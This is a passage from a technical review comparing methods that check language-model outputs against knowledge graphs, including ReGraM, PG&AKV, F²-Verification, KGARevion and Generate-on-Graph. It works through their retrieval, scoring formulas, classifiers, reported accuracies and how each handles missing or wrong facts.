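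ReGraM also starts with UMLS. It adds a list of synonyms, which links Tylenol to acetaminophen, for example, and accepts names whose spelling is at least 90% similar. This threshold lets it match misspelled names, but it can also match the names of different things. Interleukin-12 and interleukin-13 are different proteins, but their names differ in only one of 14 characters.

### How ReGraM chooses 15 triples

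Linking a drug or disease to its entry may bring up hundreds of triples, of which ReGraM keeps 15 for each sub-question. If it chose only the most relevant, it might get the same fact in several forms. Lee and colleagues therefore use a version of maximal marginal relevance, a formula from 1998 that favours relevant items but penalises repetition:

score(t) = λ × Sim(q, t) × w − (1 − λ) × max Sim(t, t′)

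Here q is the sub-question, t is a candidate triple and t′ is any triple already selected. Sim is the cosine similarity, and λ is 0.7, so relevance counts for more than variety. The weight w depends on the relation and the kind of question. For example, "treats" has a weight of 1.5 in questions about drugs and 0.6 in questions about genes.

Suppose, as an invented example, that two triples both have a weight of 1.5. The first has a similarity of 0.8 to the sub-question and 0.9 to a triple already chosen, so it scores 0.7 × 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.57. The second has a similarity of 0.6 to the sub-question and at most 0.1 to any triple already chosen, so it scores 0.63 − 0.03 = 0.60. ReGraM would take the second triple, although it is less relevant, because it is less similar to those already chosen.

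Lee and colleagues tested ReGraM without this ranking on three sets of medical questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. On short-answer questions the effect was large but inconsistent:

| Short-answer test set | With the ranking | Without |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 51.0% | 25.3% |
| MMLU-Med | 65.5% | 42.3% |
| MedDDx-Expert | 20.8% | 27.6% |

Variety apparently matters more when the model has no options to choose from, though it's unclear why the MedDDx-Expert results showed the opposite. The test of the relation weights is harder to believe. Without them, accuracy on the MedQA short answers fell to 2.9%, but it was 12.2% when Lee and colleagues also stopped splitting the questions into sub-questions. KGARevion, which has no such weights, scored 36.5%. The weights may well help, but the fall to 2.9% seems more likely to come from a malfunction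 than from the loss of the weights themselves.

A small selection of facts can also leave out some that are needed to answer the question. On short-answer questions from PubMedQA, ReGraM scored 44.7%, compared with 53.5% for KGARevion. Lee and colleagues attribute ReGraM's lower score to thin coverage in PrimeKG, combined with ReGraM's strict limits on which facts the model may use.

### When the search returns the wrong facts

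The Madam Satan case, in which a search for a nightclub returned Stevie Wonder, shows how the form of the candidate triples can lead to wrong matches. Liu and colleagues print the pseudo-graph, and three of its seven triples don't mention Madam Satan. The model had split the genre into (Madam Satan, has property, Music Genre) and (Music Genre, value, Jazz). The second triple is about as close to any jazz musician as it is to the club. A single triple, (Madam Satan, music genre, jazz), would have kept the club's name in the search.

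The pruning could then have made matters worse. "Music Genre", "Type" and "Capacity" count as subjects in this pseudo-graph, along with Madam Satan, so step 3 could keep four entities. The program ranks entities by their number of triples, which favors Stevie Wonder because his entry is long.

In another failure, every entity scored below 0.7, so the program discarded them all and left the verifier without evidence. A lower threshold would have kept some, but it would let in more irrelevant entities in other cases. Liu and colleagues don't report trying other values or how often either failure occurred. Encoders differ in how high they score related texts, so a threshold that suits one could be too strict or too lenient for another.

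Some names are too similar for any threshold to separate. Su and colleagues built the MedDDx questions around this problem by choosing, for each correct answer, the three wrong answers with the most similar embeddings. One question has the genes ADH1A, ADH1B, ADH1C and ADH4 as options. In the hardest group, the wrong answers' similarities to the correct one had a standard deviation of at most 0.02, so a fixed threshold would usually keep all of them or none. Exact codes distinguish such genes easily, but only if the model wrote the right name.

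### Searching Wikidata by meaning today

Developers no longer need to build their own index to search Wikidata this way. In October 2025, Wikimedia Deutschland opened a free vector database as part of its Wikidata Embedding Project (*Toward Reliable Generative AIs*, 2025). Chatbots and other AI systems can use it through the Model Context Protocol.

The database has vectors for entries and for relations, but not for individual triples. For each entry, a program combines the name, description, alternative names and statements into a text, and splits it into several pieces if it is too long for the encoder. Each piece repeats the name and description. A search then combines vector and keyword results by adding up, for each entry,

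1 / (60 + rank)

over every list in which it appears. An entry that comes first in one list and third in the other gets 1/61 + 1/63, or about 0.032, roughly twice the score of one that comes first in a single list. The keyword search helps with names, for which a short query gives the encoder little context. An optional second model can reorder the results, at the cost of some speed.

Wikimedia Deutschland describes the search results as starting points, not direct answers, so a checking system would need a further step, such as fetching each entry's current statements from Wikidata. *Cost-Efficient RAG for Entity Matching with LLMs* (2026) does this to decide whether two records describe the same thing. PG&AKV could do the same and then compare its pseudo-triples with the statements of a few entries, without encoding a billion triples. No study covered here has tested that combination.

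The service was still an early release in mid-2026, and its vectors came from a September 2024 copy of Wikidata. This matters little for older entries, because an outdated vector can still lead to the right entry, where the system reads the current facts. But a product added to Wikidata after that date has no vector. The database also covers only the roughly 30 million entries with a Wikipedia article, about a quarter of the total, so it leaves out any person named Yao Ming who doesn't have one.

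## Judging each claim and correcting it

After the search, a method has to identify the model's false candidates and replace them. PG&AKV uses the language model for both steps. The related methods judge candidates with a lookup, a formula or a trained classifier, then use the language model to generate new ones.

### Editing the whole graph at once

PG&AKV's editing prompt presents the evidence, grouped by entity, followed by the pseudo-graph. The program places the evidence with the highest similarity scores closest to the pseudo-graph, because Liu and colleagues expect this to help the model connect the two. The prompt also contains the question and two simple worked examples. Its instructions are to delete redundant content and add missing content so that the graph helps to solve the problem. The model then outputs a corrected graph.

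In the Vision Pro example, the corrected graph should have the M2 in place of Intel. The final prompt gives the model the question, this graph and two examples of answering from a graph. The prompt leaves out the original pseudo-graph, so a false candidate can only influence the answer if it remained after editing or if the model produces it again from its parameters.

In atomic knowledge verification, the program searches for evidence one pseudo-triple at a time, but the model then edits all the candidates together and never has to label any of them true or false. If it leaves a triple unchanged, nobody can tell whether it found support for the triple, found nothing, or overlooked it. The word "atomic" therefore describes the search better than the verification. It fits verification better in KGR, which checks a finished draft, because KGR's model compares each claim with the evidence individually.

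Editing all the triples together does have advantages. Some pseudo-triples, such as (Music Genre, value, Jazz) in the Madam Satan example, make sense only alongside the neighbouring triples. Errors can also be connected. If a pseudo-graph has Alex Shevelev dying in Moscow and Moscow as the capital of a Russian region, an editor that changes the city to Rome can also change the region. A verifier that checked the second triple separately would accept it.

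### Answers that the editing spoils

Verification can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Liu and colleagues tested for this on QALD-10 by comparing each model's final answers with its answers from the unchecked pseudo-graph. Verification introduced 15.2% of GPT-3.5's errors and 13.8% of GPT-4's. The researchers consider these shares acceptable and take GPT-4's lower share as a sign that it is the better verifier.

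These percentages are easier to judge when converted into numbers of questions. GPT-3.5 still got 51.4% of the questions wrong after verification, and 15.2% of that is about 7.8 in every 100 questions. Its score nevertheless rose by 4.2 points, so verification must have corrected about 12. The same calculation for GPT-4 gives:

| Per 100 questions | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers corrected | Net gain |
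|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7.8 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4 | 6.0 | 8.6 | 2.6 |

Verification made roughly two right answers wrong for every three wrong answers it corrected. About 11% of the answers GPT-4 had right from the unchecked graph became wrong, compared with about 18% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 also corrected a slightly smaller share of its wrong answers, 19% against 22%, so it may have been less likely to change its answers rather than more accurate. Some answers probably changed by chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on different runs.

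Liu and colleagues found that the model's main failure in editing was to append the ground graph to the pseudo-graph and leave its own triples unchanged. For the Vision Pro, the "corrected" graph would then contain both Intel and the M2, and the model would have to choose between them when answering.

If it chose Intel, the 15.2% and 13.8% would not include that mistake, because the unchecked graph would have produced the same wrong answer. The two figures therefore exclude false candidates that pass the check. Where copying did cause a new error, the candidates must have been good enough to produce a right answer, and the added evidence must have misled the model. Facts about a namesake could do this, as could a list of ten matches that crowded out the relevant one.

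### Lookup first, then distance

F²-Verification, the check that accompanies Chain-of-Knowledge prompting, uses a calculation instead of an editor. It computes a single score for the reliability of the model's evidence triples, prose explanation and answer. Wang and colleagues named it after the two things it measures, factuality and faithfulness.

To score a candidate's factuality, the program first retrieves the stored triples that have the same subject and object and looks for the same relation among them. If it finds an exact match, the candidate scores 1. If it doesn't, the candidate may still be true, so the program estimates its plausibility from the rest of the graph.

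That estimate relies on a family of methods that began with TransE, which Antoine Bordes and colleagues published in 2013. TransE gives every entity and relation in a graph a vector, and adjusts the vectors during training until, for stored triples,

subject + relation ≈ object

Unlike the sentence embeddings used in the search, these vectors come from the pattern of connections in the graph, not from the meaning of words. Suppose, as an invented example, that Yao Ming is (1, 2) and "born in" is (3, 1), which add up to (4, 3). If Shanghai is at (4, 3.5) and Beijing is at (6, 3), their squared distances from the sum are 0.25 and 4, so Shanghai is the more plausible birthplace even if the graph contains neither triple.

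TransE has trouble with relations that have many correct objects. Stevie Wonder plus "occupation" gives a single point, so training pushes singer, pianist and record producer towards that point, although they are different occupations. TransR, from 2015, gives each relation its own space and a matrix that moves entities into it. The occupations can then lie close together for the purposes of one relation and stay apart for others. The version that Wang and colleagues use is

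E(s, r, o) = ‖sM + r′ − oM‖² + α‖r′ − r‖²

Here s, r and o are the vectors for the subject, relation and object, and M is the relation's matrix. The vector r′ is a prototype of the relation, which allows for people using the same relation in somewhat different senses. The first term is the same distance as in TransE, measured in the relation's own space. The second term, weighted by α, grows as the prototype moves away from the relation's general vector.

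### Adding faithfulness

An answer can contradict the facts listed above it, so F²-Verification also compares the model's explanation with its triples. The program joins the question, triples and answer into one text, and a sentence encoder called SimCSE measures how similar that text is to the explanation. With T for the number of triples, f for each triple's factuality and u for this similarity, the reliability score is

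C = γ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_T) / T + (1 − γ) × u

Wang and colleagues set γ to 0.5 by default, which gives the two halves equal weight. Accuracy fell when they removed either half.

Similarity is a weak test of faithfulness because an explanation that reverses one detail of the triples still shares most of its words with them. Similarity couldn't distinguish Beijing from Shanghai in the search for the same reason. Averaging also dilutes errors. If nine triples score 1 and a tenth scores 0.2 because of a false claim, the average is still 0.92.

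### A distance that should be a score

A more serious problem is that the formula, as printed, raises the scores of the least plausible candidates. It averages TransR's E with the lookup result, but E is a distance, so a low value means that a triple is plausible, whereas the lookup gives a triple it finds a high value of 1. A squared distance also has no upper limit, although Wang and colleagues state that C lies between 0 and 1.

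Suppose an answer depends on three triples and the lookup finds two of them. The similarity u is 0.8. The third triple is about Yao Ming's birthplace and has one of the distances calculated above. The last column shows the result if the program first converts each distance d into 1 / (1 + d), which is one simple way to make plausible triples score close to 1.

| Third triple | Distance | C with the distance itself | C with 1 / (1 + d) |
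|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Shanghai | 0.25 | 0.775 | 0.867 |
| Born in Beijing | 4 | 1.400 | 0.767 |

Without a conversion, the false version gets the better score and exceeds the supposed maximum.

Wang and colleagues probably did convert the distance. In the slides for a 2024 conference talk, they give 1.0 for an exact match and an energy score "smaller than 1.0" for a triple that the graph lacks. But they don't give a formula for the conversion, and one remark in the paper suggests that they used the distance unconverted. The published algorithm accepts an answer whose score reaches a threshold, so a low threshold should accept nearly every answer. Yet Wang and colleagues write that a small threshold sends almost all questions back for another attempt, which would be true if low scores were good, as with a distance. Anyone who wants to reuse the method would need to know whether high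 or low scores are good before trusting them.

### Rethinking

When C falls below the threshold, the program finds the triples that score below it, adds the corresponding correct triples from the knowledge base to the prompt, and has the model start again. The program repeats this until C is high enough or it reaches a set number of rounds. If it reaches that limit first, it uses the answer with the highest score.

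The model therefore receives facts only where it went wrong. In one comparison, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo who played Mary Jane in *Spider-Man 3*. When they supplied related facts in advance, including some about the actor J.K. Simmons and an award connected with the director Miloš Forman, the model spent most of its answer explaining why they were irrelevant. When they waited until after the check to supply facts, they needed only one, that Kirsten Dunst was in the film. The model answered correctly both times, so in this example waiting for the check led to the answer more directly but did not improve accuracy.

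Accuracy rose most in the first three rounds. With thresholds below 0.25, accuracy could fall by about 2%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to injecting irrelevant or inconsistent facts. However, triples below the threshold get replacements only if the whole answer fails. In the Yao Ming example, the converted score of 0.767 would pass a threshold of 0.75, so Beijing would not be replaced.

One of their successful cases also shows that a model can reach the right answer with faulty reasoning. The question asked in which island country ferrets are popular, with Great Britain, North Carolina and a hutch among the options. The model wrote that North Carolina is in Britain and chose the hutch. After the program supplied the correct location of North Carolina, the model chose Great Britain, but its explanation was still that ferrets are popular only in North Carolina. The faithfulness score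 should catch this kind of mismatch between answer and explanation.

Lee and colleagues describe a similar problem with ReGraM, which occasionally collects the right evidence and then picks an option that doesn't fit it.

### Training a model to judge triples

KGARevion uses a trained classifier for its Review step. The input is one triple and the output is "True" or "False". Su and colleagues build the classifier by training a language model on a medical knowledge graph, in four stages:

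1. They run TransE on the graph to get a vector for each entity and relation, and keep these vectors fixed from then on.
2. They have a language model write a description template for each relation, so that the program can express any triple in words.
3. They train a small network to convert the TransE vectors into a form that the language model can use.
4. They place the converted vectors in front of an instruction to judge the triple, and train the model to reply correctly.

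The third stage is necessary because a language model has its own vectors for words, and a TransE vector means nothing to it. Let V be a table with three rows, for the subject, relation and object, after a first conversion to the right length. Let X be a table with one row for each word or word fragment in the description. The network calculates

V′ = V + softmax(VXᵀ)X

Z = V′ + norm(V′)W₁W₂

The product VXᵀ measures how well each part of the triple matches each part of the description, and softmax turns the results into weights that add up to 1. Multiplying by X then mixes the most relevant parts of the description into each row of V. The second line adjusts the result using norm, which rescales the numbers, and W₁ and W₂, which are learned in training. Z still has three rows, and the model treats them like three extra words at the start of the prompt.

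For the last stage, Su and colleagues use LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. This takes much less compute than retraining the whole model.

The graph vectors should help most with names that look alike. The names HSPA8 and HSPA1B are nearly the same, but the two genes have different connections in PrimeKG, so TransE can separate their vectors. The classifier can also judge a triple that PrimeKG doesn't contain, which an exact lookup can't do.

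However, the classifier can get a stored fact wrong because it never looks anything up when it judges. It relies on what it learned from PrimeKG in training, so a correction to the graph would have no effect until someone retrained it. Classifiers of this kind also usually learn what "false" means from stored triples in which a program has replaced one entry at random. Such triples are often absurd, so a language model's mistakes, which tend to be plausible, may be harder to detect.

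Triples that the classifier accepts go into the verified set, along with those whose names have no entry in the graph. Rejected triples go to the Revise step.

ReGraM has a similar classifier, the Reviewer, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Lee and colleagues also trained with LoRA. It scores each triple and accepts those that reach 0.5. A higher threshold would let fewer false triples through but reject more true ones, and in medicine accepting a false triple may well be more dangerous than rejecting a true one. The Reviewer works only in HYBRID mode, because the other two modes produce no proposed triples.

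### Revising without the right answer

In KGARevion's Revise step, the language model adjusts the rejected triples and may add others that cover more of the medical concepts in the question. The classifier checks the new versions, and the cycle repeats for a set number of rounds. The model then answers using only the triples the classifier has accepted. ReGraM allows two rounds and prompts the model to fix inconsistencies in a triple's meaning or in its use of the permitted relations.

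PG&AKV and Chain-of-Knowledge give the model facts from the knowledge base. KGARevion uses the graph only to review triples, so a model that writes a false triple gets a rejection but not the correct fact. It then has to revise the triple using only what it learned in training. That may be enough if its training covered the correct fact, but it won't supply one that was missing.

Repeated guessing also gives false triples several chances to pass. Suppose the classifier wrongly accepts a false triple with probability p, the model's guesses are all false, and each judgment is independent of the others. After k rounds of revision, the chance that one of the false triples has got through is

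1 − (1 − p)^(k + 1)

With p at 10%, this is 10% without revision, 27% after two rounds and 34% after three. The true increase is probably smaller, since a classifier that rejects one false triple will tend to reject similar ones. But the calculation shows why extra rounds don't necessarily help, and the results are erratic. Su and colleagues report that KGARevion with Llama 3.1 answered 40.9% of the 245 questions in the multiple-choice version of MedDDx-Expert correctly with at most one round of revision, 34.2% with at most two and 44.7% with at most three.

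### One false triple, three verifiers

The verifiers' differences are easiest to see with a single false candidate, (Yao Ming, born in, Beijing). This example assumes that the knowledge base contains (Yao Ming, born in, Shanghai) and that each verifier works as intended. KGARevion's classifier covers only medicine, so the example also assumes a similar one trained on a general graph.

| Verifier | What it receives | What it produces | What happens next |
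|---|---|---|---|
| Exact lookup | The candidate | No match | A TransR score, then possibly a correct triple from the knowledge base |
| Trained classifier | The candidate's vectors and description | "False" | The model writes a new candidate |
| Language model as editor | All candidates and the ground graph | (Yao Ming, born in, Shanghai) | The model answers |

The lookup finds only that the triple is missing, because it searches for stored triples that connect Yao Ming with Beijing and so doesn't return Shanghai. A search by subject and relation would return Shanghai and reveal a contradiction, since a person has only one birthplace. But some relations allow several objects. If the model outputs that Stevie Wonder is a drummer and the graph lists him as a singer, both can be true. A program must therefore check that a relation allows only one object before treating a different object as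 a contradiction.

If the knowledge base has "place of birth" instead of "born in", the lookup will also miss the true triple about Shanghai. TransR can't help, because it has no vector for a relation that isn't in the graph.

The classifier goes further and rejects the candidate, but "False" doesn't indicate which part is wrong. The model could replace Beijing with Shanghai or Nanjing, or it could change the relation and write that Yao once played in Beijing. That last claim might be true and pass the review, but it wouldn't answer the question of where he was born. Su and colleagues intend the Review step to check revised triples for relevance as well as correctness, but their instruction for the classifier covers only correctness.

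The editor is the only one of the three that receives the question, the false candidate and the true fact together, so it can make the correction immediately. It is also the only one that can fail to use the evidence without any record of the failure.

### Does a model favour its own candidates?

Liu and colleagues list as a limitation that a model checking its own pseudo-graph may be biased towards what it wrote, and they consider adding a separate verification module in future work. The concern is reasonable, because whatever made the model write Beijing the first time is still present in the model when it reads the evidence.

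Their results don't establish that this happens, however. Such a bias could lead a model to copy in the evidence and leave the candidates alone, but so could a tendency to leave long editing tasks unfinished or a misreading of the instruction. A direct test would give the same pseudo-graphs to two editors, the model that wrote them and another of similar ability, and compare how many false triples each left in place. Repeating the test with pseudo-graphs written by the second model would help show whether one model is simply the better editor.

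A separate verifier may share the errors of the model it checks. ReGraM's Reviewer and the model whose triples it judges are both versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and LoRA leaves almost all of the original weights unchanged. If the original model learned a false fact from its training text, the Reviewer probably learned it too, and only the training on PrimeKG counteracts it. A lookup doesn't depend on what the model learned, so it is the most independent check, although it can't interpret unusual wording.

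The more certain benefit of a separate verifier is a verdict on each triple. A developer can count the verdicts, compare them with human judgments and adjust the threshold. The program can also enforce them. In PG&AKV, for example, a verifier could mark each candidate as supported, contradicted or unresolved before the editing, and the program could delete every contradicted triple from the edited graph, whether or not the editor had changed it. This would remove Intel even if the editor had added the M2 without deleting Intel. The verifier's own mistakes would do more harm, however, because the editor could no longer keep a true triple that the verifier had marked as contradicted.

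## When the knowledge base is silent or wrong

A knowledge graph that lists Marie Curie as a citizen of Poland neither supports nor contradicts the claim that she was a citizen of Australia, because a person can have several citizenships. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023) use this case in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* to explain two ways to interpret a missing statement. The closed-world assumption treats it as false, which would mean Curie was not an Australian citizen, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown.

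General-purpose knowledge graphs need the open-world assumption, which treats a missing fact as unknown rather than false. Razniewski and colleagues use a sample entry that lists only Polish citizenship for Curie, although she also held Russian and French citizenship. A program that treated missing facts as false would correctly reject Australian citizenship, but it would also wrongly reject Russian and French citizenship.

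Coverage is the share of the true facts that a knowledge base contains, usually for one kind of fact at a time:

coverage = true facts in the knowledge base / all true facts

For Curie's citizenships, it is one in three. Gaps arise because sources are incomplete, extraction software misses facts, and editors have limited time. Razniewski and colleagues decline to name a real incomplete entry because whenever they did so in earlier papers, readers filled the gap.

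Knowledge bases also contain very few negative statements, because the number of things that are not true of Curie is practically unlimited. A program can therefore refute a claim only if a stored fact excludes it, as a different birthplace would. Invented awards, occupations and citizenships nearly always remain unresolved.

An exception is a list known to be complete. If a source gives the number of physics Nobel laureates as 218 and the graph has 218 names, a claim that anyone else won is false. Razniewski and colleagues also consider the closed-world assumption reasonable for a company's own records of staff or orders. So the best assumption can differ between relations in the same graph.

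### Keep, delete, estimate or label

KGARevion counts a triple as factually wrong if both of its names match entries in PrimeKG and the classifier outputs "False". If either name has no match, KGARevion keeps the triple, because Su and colleagues attribute the missing match to incomplete knowledge in the graph.

This rule lets through claims about things that don't exist. Suppose a model invents a drug called zelvorin and writes (zelvorin, indication, retinitis pigmentosa). PrimeKG has no entry for zelvorin, so the triple joins the verified set, and the model answers as if the claim had passed a check. If the model had instead linked a real drug to the wrong disease, the classifier could have rejected the triple.

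The rule may also explain KGARevion's apparent robustness to a change of graph. The method still performed well when Su and colleagues replaced PrimeKG, which has about 129,000 entries, with OGB-biokg, which has about 94,000. They conclude that it depends little on any one graph because it uses the graph only for checking. But a graph with fewer entries probably leaves more triples unchecked.

*Trustful LLMs* (Zhu and Mandivarapu, 2024) does the opposite in a system that answers customers' questions about Microsoft products. The program extracts triples from the retrieved documents and from the model's draft. If the subject of a draft triple doesn't appear in the documents' triples, the program deletes the triple and the sentence it came from. Otherwise, it keeps the triple or replaces the part that is wrong. The program would delete a sentence about Zelvorin, including any correct claims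 in it.

Zhu and Mandivarapu acknowledge that content from outside the documents "may not always be a hallucination". Deleting such content seems to have done little harm in their tests. GPT-4 rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how closely the answers of Phi-3.5, a small model, matched reference answers. The rating was 3.49 with retrieval alone and 4.52 with the correction step, which removed 18% of the entities in the drafts. However, a company's documentation of its own products is close to a closed world, so the result may not carry over to general questions.

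A third option is to estimate whether an unresolved claim is plausible, as F²-Verification does with TransR. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) similarly proposes missing facts, using vectors learned from the graph and statistics on which relations usually go with which types of entity. The language model only chooses among these proposals, which reduces the risk of fabrication because the new facts don't come from its memory. However, Beijing is a plausible birthplace for a Chinese basketball player, so a plausibility score could easily favour it over Shanghai even when Shanghai is correct.

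Finally, a program can keep the claim and label it as unverified. When ReGraM finds no facts for a sub-question, it prompts the model to begin the answer with "Based on general knowledge,". The label may not reach the user, though. A later prompt has the model combine its answers to the sub-questions into a "final, conclusive answer", and that prompt doesn't mention the labels.

PG&AKV has no fixed policy for unresolved claims and leaves the decision to the model that edits the pseudo-graph.

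### One hundred candidates

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a model writes 100 candidate facts, 70 true and 30 false, and the program matches them to the knowledge base perfectly. The knowledge base contains 42 of the true ones and contradicts 15 of the false ones, which leaves 28 true and 15 false candidates unresolved. The right-hand column repeats the example with a more complete knowledge base. In both cases the program removes every contradicted candidate fact.

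| | Lower coverage | Higher coverage |
|---|---|---|
| True candidates supported | 42 of 70 | 63 of 70 |
| False candidates contradicted | 15 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Unresolved | 28 true, 15 false | 7 true, 6 false |
| Result if the program keeps unresolved claims | 85 claims, 15 false | 76 claims, 6 false |
| Result if it deletes them | 42 claims, none false | 63 claims, none false |

With lower coverage, keeping the unresolved claims reduces the share of false ones from 30% to about 18%. Deleting them removes the last 15 of the 30 false claims but also loses 28 true ones, which is 40% of what the model got right. Deletion is therefore worthwhile only if a false claim does nearly twice as much harm as a true one does good, and in medicine it may well do far more harm than that.

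With higher coverage, the choice between keeping and deleting unresolved claims matters less. Keeping them leaves 6 false claims out of 76, or about 8%, and deleting them removes only 7 true claims.

The example also shows that a gap in the knowledge base is only weak evidence about a claim. Before the check, a candidate had a 70% chance of being true. If the check leaves it unresolved, that chance falls to 65% (28 out of 43) with lower coverage and 54% (7 out of 13) with higher coverage. The drop is larger with higher coverage because the base would probably have contained the fact if it were true.

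Labels also work better when the knowledge base has higher coverage. The program would mark 13 of the 76 remaining claims as unverified with the more complete base, but 43 of 85 with the less complete one, and a reader would probably start to ignore that many warnings.

### Does better coverage reduce errors in practice?

Lee and colleagues compared PrimeKG's coverage of five medical domains with the errors in ReGraM's short answers. GPT-4o scored how far each answer conflicted with the reference answer, and a lower score is better.

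| Domain | Coverage | Inconsistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Questions spanning several domains | 83.52% | 6.83 |
| Drugs and therapies | 68.14% | 5.08 |
| Genes and proteins | 60.30% | 5.97 |
| Pathways and metabolism | 26.31% | 5.42 |
| Diseases and symptoms | 15.66% | 7.16 |

Lee and colleagues see a general trend for inconsistencies to fall as coverage rises, though they note that questions spanning several domains don't fit it. The correlation between the coverage and inconsistency columns is only about −0.15, where −1 would be a perfect downward linear trend and 0 would be no linear trend.

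The correlation also depends heavily on one test set. Each domain's score is a simple average over up to seven test sets, and the MedQA questions that span several domains scored 25, while no other figure in the breakdown is above 15. Without MedQA in any of the five averages, the correlation becomes about −0.97. The trend may be real, but five data points that shift this much can't establish it.

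The scores are also hard to reconcile with the paper's main results, where ReGraM's inconsistency score on MedDDx-Basic is 30.5. None of the five domains scores above 14.3 on that test set. An average can't be higher than every score it averages, so the two sets of figures must come from different calculations.

The short-answer questions from PubMedQA are more direct evidence of what thin coverage does. ReGraM scored 8.8 percentage points below KGARevion on them, which Lee and colleagues attribute to sparse evidence, strict limits on its use, and cautious verification. Verification is probably not at fault, because removing the Reviewer lowered ReGraM's score on these questions further, from 44.7% to 39.0%. The restrictions on which facts and entities the model may use seem a more likely cause, since KGARevion lets the model contribute what it remembers.

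ReGraM's answers to the same questions also had a lower inconsistency score than KGARevion's, 24.4 against 36.0. They were correct less often but conflicted less with the reference answers, possibly because many were vague or incomplete. In the multiple-choice version, where the model only had to choose yes, no or maybe, ReGraM was 10.1 points ahead.

### Letting the model fill the gaps

*Generate-on-Graph* has the model supply missing facts instead of restricting it when facts are missing. Xu, He and colleagues (2024) tested this on graphs they had deliberately made incomplete. They took 1,000 questions from each of two test sets, ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) and WebQuestionsSP (WebQSP), and found the Freebase triples that lead to each answer. They then deleted each of these triples with a probability of 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, along with any other direct link between the same two entries.

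One of their examples asks for the time zone of the area where Apple has its headquarters. The graph still places the headquarters in Cupertino, but the triple with Cupertino's time zone is gone. The method then works as follows:

1. The program selects the most relevant triples found so far, such as the one that places Cupertino in California.
2. The model uses these and its own memory to write the missing triple, and repeats this several times.
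3. The model reviews the results and keeps those it considers most likely to be correct.

If the model still can't answer, the program searches one step further from the last entry. Repetition helps against mistakes that vary between attempts, but a factual error that the model makes every time will remain and probably pass the review too.

The table gives GPT-3.5's percentage of correct answers. The last row is for step-by-step reasoning without a graph.

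| Key triples deleted | CWQ | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 78.7 |
| 20% | 44.9 | 70.8 |
| 40% | 44.3 | 66.6 |
| 60% | 36.2 | 62.6 |
| 80% | 34.4 | 56.5 |
| No graph | 38.8 | 62.2 |

Generate-on-Graph handles gaps in the graph much better than a method that relies on exact queries. ChatKBQA, which translates each question into a query, saw its score on CWQ fall from 76.5% to 39.3% when 40% of the key triples were missing. But a very incomplete graph can be worse than none. On CWQ, GPT-3.5 did better without a graph than with one that had lost 60% of the key triples. Xu and colleagues list this among Generate-on-Graph's limitations.

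The generated triples seem to contribute little. With another model, Qwen-1.5, and 40% of the key triples missing, accuracy on CWQ was 48.6% without the generating step and 50.6% with it, a difference of 20 questions in 1,000. Elsewhere the paper reports 49.2% for what appears to be the same test. Much of the method's advantage over earlier ones may therefore come from better searching.

Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, later used the deleted triples as an answer key. Only 3–14% of the triples that Generate-on-Graph added matched the key. The test is strict, because a true triple that isn't in the key counts as wrong. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, was also fairly small. Still, accepting every triple the model proposes evidently lets in many bad ones.

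Their own system, TGComplete, looks for a missing fact in text, mainly Wikipedia, and leaves the gap open if it finds too little support. It first rejects any candidate that conflicts with the graph on a relation that allows only one object, such as place of birth. It then scores the rest:

score = 0.35 × agreement + 0.65 × entailment

Agreement rises from 0 to 1 with the number of articles in which both entities appear in the same passage. The model rates whether the passages establish the fact, and entailment is 1 for yes, 0.6 for unsure and 0 for no. A candidate needs a score of at least 0.5. One passage that establishes the fact is enough because it contributes 0.65, while articles that only mention both names contribute at most 0.35 in total. If the score is too low, the program searches up to two more times with the same threshold.

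With this check, 15–21% of the added triples matched the key, but 24–50% of the candidates that TGComplete rejected were correct. Text has gaps, as graphs do. Kang and colleagues found no supporting passage for 76–96% of the correct triples, even when they searched the whole collection. Many facts in Freebase are about obscure subjects or must be pieced together from several sentences or documents.

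The stricter policy of leaving gaps open made no detectable difference to the share of correct answers. Kang and colleagues traced which triples each correct answer depended on and found that 95–97% of these answers didn't need any unsupported addition. So the policy's main benefit was a cleaner record of evidence for anyone who later checks the reasoning.

### Wrong and outdated entries

Each of these policies relies on the knowledge base being correct. If a recorded fact is wrong, the check can replace a true statement with a false one. In the example with 100 candidates, suppose 2 of the 42 facts that support true claims are recorded incorrectly. Whatever the policy for unresolved claims, the program would then find two true claims contradicted. Deleting them would remove two facts from the answer, while changing them to match the knowledge base would add two errors that appear to be supported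 by it.

Old facts can have the same effect. A copy of Wikidata from early 2025 could list the M2 as the Vision Pro's processor but not the M5, which came later. If a model with newer training data wrote that the headset has an M5, a verifier that allowed only one processor would replace a correct statement with an outdated one.

Sui, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?*, tested how much error a model can tolerate in the facts it receives. They wrote open-ended questions, such as why Nixon chose to resign in 1974, retrieved related facts from DBpedia, a graph built from Wikipedia, and scored the model's answers with FActScore. GPT-4o scored 55.3% without the graph, 72.5% with separate triples and about 75% with paths or larger connected pieces of the graph. Since DBpedia and FActScore both rely on Wikipedia, some of this gain may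 come from the shared source.

Next, they corrupted the graph in four ways. The examples here are invented.

| Change | What (Yao Ming, born in, Shanghai) might become |
|---|---|
| Swap the relations of two triples | (Yao Ming, plays for, Shanghai) |
| Replace the relation with a similar but incorrect one | (Yao Ming, died in, Shanghai) |
| Attach a different object | (Yao Ming, born in, Nanjing) |
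| Delete the triple | No triple |

Deleting facts from the graph leaves gaps, while the other three changes introduce errors. When the model received separate triples or paths, the graph stopped helping once Sui and colleagues had altered about half of it. Beyond that point, the model did better reasoning step by step without the graph. Replacing relations did more damage and removed the benefit at about 40%. Larger connected pieces of the graph held up better, perhaps because the surrounding facts made the errors easier to notice.

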